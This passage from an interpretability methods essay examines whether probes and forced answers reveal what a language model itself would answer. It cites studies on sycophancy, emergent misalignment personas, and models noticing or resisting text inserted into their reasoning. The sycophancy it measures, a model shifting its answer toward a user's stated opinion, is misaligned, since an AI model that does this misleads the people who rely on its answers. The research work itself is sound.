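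This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect factual errors, because the probe fails when the model is confidently mistaken. But a researcher who wants to know which answer the model represents as correct should expect the readout to follow the verdict in those cases. The conflicts are also a selected sample, so they don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Other work supports this. *Not One Belief* (2026) fits a truth probe on the first turn of a dialogue and then freezes it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output changed with the answer that the model kept after the user's next turn. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a probe fitted only on examples where the model complies with instructions cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, even when truth is still linearly recoverable from the activations. In both cases, the remedy is to include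 examples in which the true answer differs from the one the model kept or was told to give.

### Keeping the answer and changing the context

A reverse design removes every difference in the answer's words by supplying the same answer twice in different contexts. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats reptiles? Yes" end in the same token, but only the first answer is true. The questions now differ, so the item effect returns. Forcing "No" after both questions as well allows a double subtraction:

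$$[r(\text{mammals},\text{yes}) - r(\text{mammals},\text{no})] - [r(\text{reptiles},\text{yes}) - r(\text{reptiles},\text{no})].$$

In the additive model used earlier, the item effects cancel within each bracket, and subtracting one bracket from the other removes the answer-word effect. If the match effect is +1 for a fitting answer and −1 for an unfitting one, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4.

Most studies that hold the answer fixed do so to measure the effect of the context. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, holds the response fixed and compares a reckless speaker with a cautious one to find how the description changes the model's state. Because the difference could still reflect the vocabulary of the system prompts, the study repeats the procedure with prompts that vary style or topic. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the speaker directions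 overlapped with the style directions by 0.182 and with the topic directions by 0.097, while speaker directions from different domains overlapped with each other by 0.513. Style therefore explains part of the difference but not most of it.

Sycophancy research shows how the two designs differ on the same material. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with and without a user's stated opinion, and forced an answer that agreed with the opinion or one that opposed it. Comparing the two answers while the opinion is present measures how agreeing differs from disagreeing, but they warn that this may mix sycophancy with the identity of the answer. They instead held the answer fixed and compared the prompts with and without the opinion, which measures what the opinion adds. They also balanced the answer labels across items, so neither label went with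 agreement more often.

Their fixed-answer direction may partly detect that the prompt contains an opinion, whether or not the opinion influences the answer. To measure that influence, they left the answer open and used a double difference:

$$\Delta = (z_{\text{agree}} - z_{\text{oppose}})_{\text{opinion}} - (z_{\text{agree}} - z_{\text{oppose}})_{\text{no opinion}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means stating the opinion moved the model's preference towards it. A model that would have agreed anyway gets a $\Delta$ near zero.

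Irrelevant changes of context can also change a readout. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) kept a claim fixed and varied the statement before it. They used statements that supported or contradicted the claim, negated versions of those statements, unrelated statements, and random characters. Truth probes on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters responded to the relevant statements, but unrelated text and random characters often changed their outputs too. An experiment that changes the context therefore needs a meaningless change for comparison, just as an experiment that changes the answer needs an arbitrary word.

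| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at the embedding layer | The answer tokens alone predict the label | Wording that reaches the reading through attention |
| Arbitrary words as answers | Any change of word would produce the same difference | Unexpectedness and broken format |
| Swapped codewords | The particular answer token | The effect of affirming as such; failure to follow the code |
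| Answer without its question | Style, length and topic of the answer | Unexpectedness given the question; the model's verdict |
| Shuffled labels | Chance and errors in the test | Anything that really correlates with the label |
| Hashed answers | A leak unrelated to the wording | The wording itself |
| Adjustment for log-probability and length | Linear effects of likelihood and length | Nonlinear effects; the model's verdict |
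| False answers that are more probable | A readout that favours probable answers | Wording; the model's verdict |
| Cases where truth and verdict conflict | Whichever of the two the readout fails to follow | Other features that go with the one it follows |
| Same answer in different contexts | All differences in the answer's words | Any other effect of the changed context |

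## What a forced answer shows about the model's own answer

Even a readout that passes every control in the table above leaves open what the model would have answered by itself. When a model answers freely, it chooses an answer and then processes the text that contains it:

$$a \sim P(a \mid q), \qquad h = h(q, a).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws the answer $a$ from its probabilities for the question $q$. In a forced run, the researcher chooses $a$ and the model only processes it. The activation after "No" therefore comes from a model that has read "No", however likely it was to choose that word itself.

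A readout can rank the correct answer higher and still fail to predict the model's own answer. Two models preferred "Yes" on all 80 of Ding and Zhang's questions, although "No" was correct for 42 of them. A readout that always ranked the correct answer higher would favour "No" on those 42 questions, so it would predict each model's answer on only the other 38.

A forced comparison also leaves out every unlisted answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a drug is safe during pregnancy. It answers "It depends on the dose" 60% of the time, declines to answer 25% of the time, and says "Yes" 10% of the time and "No" 5% of the time. Renormalising over "Yes" and "No" gives "Yes" a share of two thirds, although the model says it only 10% of the time. Adding a hedge and a refusal to the candidates helps only partly, because the probability of each is split across many possible wordings.

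### Before and after the reasoning

When a model normally reasons before it answers, forcing an answer at the start of the reply also skips the reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured how much skipping it changes the answer. They asked Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a language model for predicting news events, questions such as where a court hearing would take place. In one condition, the model reasoned and then gave an answer with a stated confidence. In the other, the researchers opened the reply with an empty reasoning block and the marker that introduces the answer. They call this forced answering, but the model still chose what to write after the marker, so it is an answer stem. They collected ten replies per question in each condition.

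| Questions | Answer without reasoning matches the usual free answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

On at least a third of the questions, the model's answer without reasoning differed from the one it usually gave. Skipping the reasoning may not explain all of these mismatches, because free answers vary from sample to sample, and a second batch would not always have the same most common answer.

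Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is mostly fixed before the reasoning begins. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set, but this doesn't establish their conclusion on its own, because answers can change while accuracy stays the same. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. The other 24% presumably ended in a different wrong answer.

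They also compared the probabilities from a single pass after the stem with the answers the model gave when sampled repeatedly after the same stem. The correlation was 0.982. This is a good reason to replace many samples with one pass, but it doesn't show what the model answers after reasoning, because both measurements used the stem. The single pass also revealed plausible answers that 50 samples had missed.

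The probabilities after the stem can still help a researcher decide when reasoning is worth using. Sarfati and colleagues divided the main test set into thirds by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. Accuracy without reasoning was 54% in the most concentrated third, 35% in the middle and 9% in the most spread out, and reasoning added 2, 4 and 4 points, respectively. A classifier that used this spread to skip some of the reasoning reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one point, though the model's individual answers may have changed.

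A stem can also come after the reasoning, to recover an answer that the model worked out but did not state clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses one to study self-correction, where a model reviews its first response and answers again. The scoring software marks a first response wrong if it can't find an answer, often because the model ran out of tokens. If the revised response states its answer clearly, the model appears to have corrected a mistake. To test whether the problem was only formatting, Chen and colleagues added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the first responses with no detectable answer and let the model generate up to 32 more tokens.

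The table shows how often each approach produced a correct answer from an unreadable response. The revision figures follow from the pass marks Chen and colleagues report.

| Qwen3.5 model and dataset | Short continuation | Full revision |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 63.5% | 19.2% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 57.1% | 38% |
| 4B, TriviaQA (12 responses) | 8.3% | 8% |
| 9B, MMLU | 65.8% | 70% |
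| 9B, MATH | 39.1% | 47% |
| 4B, MATH | 37.8% | 43% |
| 4B, MMLU | 41.3% | 56% |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 26.7% | 47% |

Chen and colleagues counted the continuation as a success if it was at least 80% as accurate as the revision, and it was in six of the eight cases. The rule is lenient, since revision still recovered more answers in three of those six. The GSM8K result is the most convincing, because asking the model to finish its sentence worked much better than asking it to reconsider. In the last two rows, revision may have done more than repair the format.

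As a check, Chen and colleagues added the same stem to responses whose answers were already readable, and the model repeated its answer at least 98% of the time in all eight cases. This confirms that the software could read the continuations, but not that the unreadable responses contained a settled answer, because in the check the model could copy what it had already written. They call the experiment exploratory, partly because they changed the software after seeing where it had failed.

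In another experiment, Chen and colleagues blocked every next token except the permitted option letters or digits, which made every answer readable. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the apparent gain from revision fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Responses that had been readable both times accounted for only 0.8 points. A model that was about to hedge would still have to produce a letter, and they acknowledge that forcing the format prompts a new answer rather than simply uncovering an old one.

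### Likelihoods that look committed

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, where models reason in activations, forced likelihoods seemed to settle on "yes" or "no" well before a probe did. The researchers kept only questions to which repeated sampling had produced both answers. At each of the six reasoning steps, they calculated

$$SS = \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}}),$$

which is near 0 when one answer dominates and 0.5 when both have equal support. It was low for the forced likelihoods and higher for the probe.

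The score is the same whichever answer is more probable, so probabilities of 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no" give the same value as the reverse. A low score therefore doesn't show that the likelihoods favoured the answer the model went on to give, and the model had given both answers to these questions.

The probe's result is also hard to interpret. The main text describes a method that turns each step's activation into next-token probabilities in a separate prompt, but the appendix describes linear classifiers trained to predict the final answer. If the researchers used the classifiers, a high score may only reflect the classifiers' uncertainty. A classifier that has learned nothing gives both answers a probability of about 0.5, even if the model's answer is already fixed.

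Other experiments in the paper show more directly that an early answer can still change. On CommonsenseQA, after only a few steps, the models could correctly answer most of the questions they ever solved. Yet replacing a single step's activation with zeros changed some final answers, usually fewer than 10%. On arithmetic problems, it changed 10% to 20% or more for several models. The researchers warn that zeroing an activation may put the model in a state it would never normally reach, so these rates don't show how often answers change in ordinary use.

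### The final answer and the next word

A readout can also appear to detect the model's answer when it has only detected the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on replies that discuss several candidates before reaching a conclusion. They took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate and fitted one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. On a synthetic reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the name was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%.

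The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. Readout accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, and it fell to 39% two tokens afterwards. A researcher who measured only at the last token before the answer might have concluded that the answer had been fixed much earlier.

Han and colleagues also found a setting where the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. The table gives accuracy above each probe's baseline, in percentage points.

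| Model and task | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic task | 73 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic task | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23 | 63 |

The MMLU experiment used a different kind of probe and many more read positions, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Han and colleagues tried to match the conditions, but their probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the synthetic task. The MMLU probe seemed to follow the model's own answer. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%. It also worked at positions before the model had written any option letter, so it was not just copying recent text.

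Han and colleagues then tested whether changing the next word would change the final answer. On the synthetic task, they replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This suggests that the next word can change without changing the final answer, but they treat the result as exploratory. Their attempt to steer the final answer along a probe's direction was inconclusive because it changed none of 400 answers, even where it should have worked.

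With a one-word reply, no probe can separate these signals at the last token before the answer, because the next word is the final answer. The same problem occurs inside a longer candidate, since after "Mount" the activation must contain whatever the model uses to predict "Everest". Reading after the complete candidate avoids this, but the activation may then reflect the next word, which might start a correction if the answer was false.

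### Whether models treat supplied text as their own

Identical text gives identical activations, so nothing inside the model can distinguish a forced "Yes" from a sampled one. The model can only detect that an answer is improbable given the question. Suppose half of all runs are free, and in the other half a researcher forces "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. If the model chooses answer $a$ with probability $p$ in the free runs, the probability that someone forced it is

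$$P(\text{forced} \mid a) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + p}.$$

The probability that an answer was forced is 98% if the model would choose that answer 1% of the time, and 34% if it would choose it 99% of the time. A model could therefore detect that an answer was forced if it would almost never give that answer, but not if it would have given it anyway. If surprise accounts for part of the difference between two forced readings, that part contains information about the model's own answer, though the answer's log-probability measures this more directly.

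*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that a model can use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to give an answer. Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 reply with an out-of-place word, "bread", and in the next turn the model described the reply as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test after adding a vector that represents "bread" to the activations before the forced reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this behaviour most strongly among the Claude models in the study. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

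Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice supplied text. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text. They also recorded whether the model's continuation returned to its usual preference.

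Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their location, and never flagged its own text. Four of the eight models performed above chance. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With the most effective one, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Noticing the text and resisting it were nearly unrelated across models and conditions, with a correlation of 0.08. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

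| Place of the inserted text | Noticed it but followed it | Returned to its preference without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the text, and an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. A forced "Yes" or "No" has almost no style, so resistance is probably the more common problem for this control. If the model starts to move away from the forced answer in the text that follows, a reading taken there reflects the correction as well as the answer. The researcher can avoid this by taking the reading at the answer or at a fixed token immediately after it.

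Models sometimes appear to recognize their own text when they are responding to other cues. When Wang and colleagues showed models long records of software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label the successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all the records as not its own, including most of its own successes. In some transcripts, the software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models labeled the text as not their own. Forced and free runs should therefore have exactly the same formatting, including markup that users never see.

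Models can also react to supplied text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its next-token probability on a few tokens. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model over all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (entropy units based on natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

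A forced answer may also have a different effect in plain text than inside the chat template, depending on how the developer trained the model. In OLMo-3 32B, the base model had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After training on example responses, entropy was lower on its own text only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply. After further training on preferences between responses, the difference also appeared in text attributed to the user and in text without a chat template.

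G. and Lindsey also found a difference in activations. They grouped tokens by how surprising each one was and how uncertain the model was about the next one, then averaged the activations in each group. The averages traced curves through activation space. They then replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with another model's text, keeping the reading model and the format the same. The curves for the model's own turns and for the replacements lay in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The replacements came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a fairly small model, so content or quality may have contributed as much to the difference as authorship.

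Adding the direction for surprise changed the model's entropy, but adding the directions for entropy had little effect. This fits the argument from identical text, because a model can calculate surprise from the question and the answer without information about who wrote them.

### Probes fitted on own and supplied answers

If a model represents its own text differently from supplied text, a probe fitted on supplied answers may not work on answers the model generates. The results described earlier are mixed. Lu's verdict directions, which came from generated answers, also worked on forced option letters. But Armstrong and colleagues' direction from supplied answers did not help rank generated ones, and one probe in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests did much worse on generated answers.

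None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the answers' source, because the dataset, length or format also changed. A cleaner test would use four answers to each question: a correct one and a wrong one from the model, and a correct one and a wrong one of similar length from another source. The researcher would fit one probe on the model's own answers and another on the supplied ones, then test both on held-out answers from each source. If each probe scored 0.85 on the kind of answer it was trained on and 0.70 on the other, the source would matter. If both probes scored 0.85 on supplied answers and 0.70 on the model's own, the model's own mistakes would just be harder to detect.

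A forced "Yes" or "No" produces the same activation as the same word sampled, so forced and sampled answers differ only in which examples they provide. The model's own answers include only the question-answer pairs it tends to give. Forced answers supply the missing pairs, but they also train the probe on pairs that rarely occur in the model's ordinary output.

### Testing a forced reading against free answers

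To test whether a forced reading predicts the model's own answer, a researcher should first ask the model the question as users would, without an answer stem and with reasoning if the model normally reasons. The researcher then samples several replies and sorts them into "Yes", "No", refusals, hedges and anything else. Ten samples are enough only when the model is fairly consistent. If it says "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" otherwise, ten samples will contain more "No" than "Yes" answers about 5% of the time and an equal number about 10% of the time.

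For one-word replies without reasoning, the probabilities at the end of the prompt give the same answer frequencies as sampling would, as long as the sampling rule doesn't change those probabilities. The option mass at that position shows how often the model would say something else. Researchers should measure it on the prompt without a stem, because a stem can raise the option mass by preventing the hedges or refusals they want to count.

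The researcher can then compare the answer that the forced reading favours with the answer the model usually gives. Raw agreement can be misleading. If the model says "Yes" to 90 of 100 questions, a reading that always favours "Yes" agrees with it 90% of the time. Averaging the agreement over the two answers corrects for this:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{reading favours yes} \mid \text{model says yes}) + P(\text{reading favours no} \mid \text{model says no})\right].$$

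The reading that always favours "Yes" now scores 0.5, the same as guessing. But with only ten "No" answers, each of those questions can change $A$ by 0.05, so the test needs a reasonable number of both answers.

It also needs questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A readout that perfectly identifies the correct answer will match the model's answer on those 80, although it carries no information about when the model will err. Only the 20 errors distinguish it from a readout of the model's own answer, which would match on all 100. Han and colleagues' result on the 102 wrong answers comes from a test of this kind, though their probe read the model's reasoning and not a forced answer.

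Sometimes the test is impossible because the model never gives one of the answers on its own. Forcing that answer can still show which candidate the model prefers or represents as correct, but there are no unforced examples of it to check the reading against.
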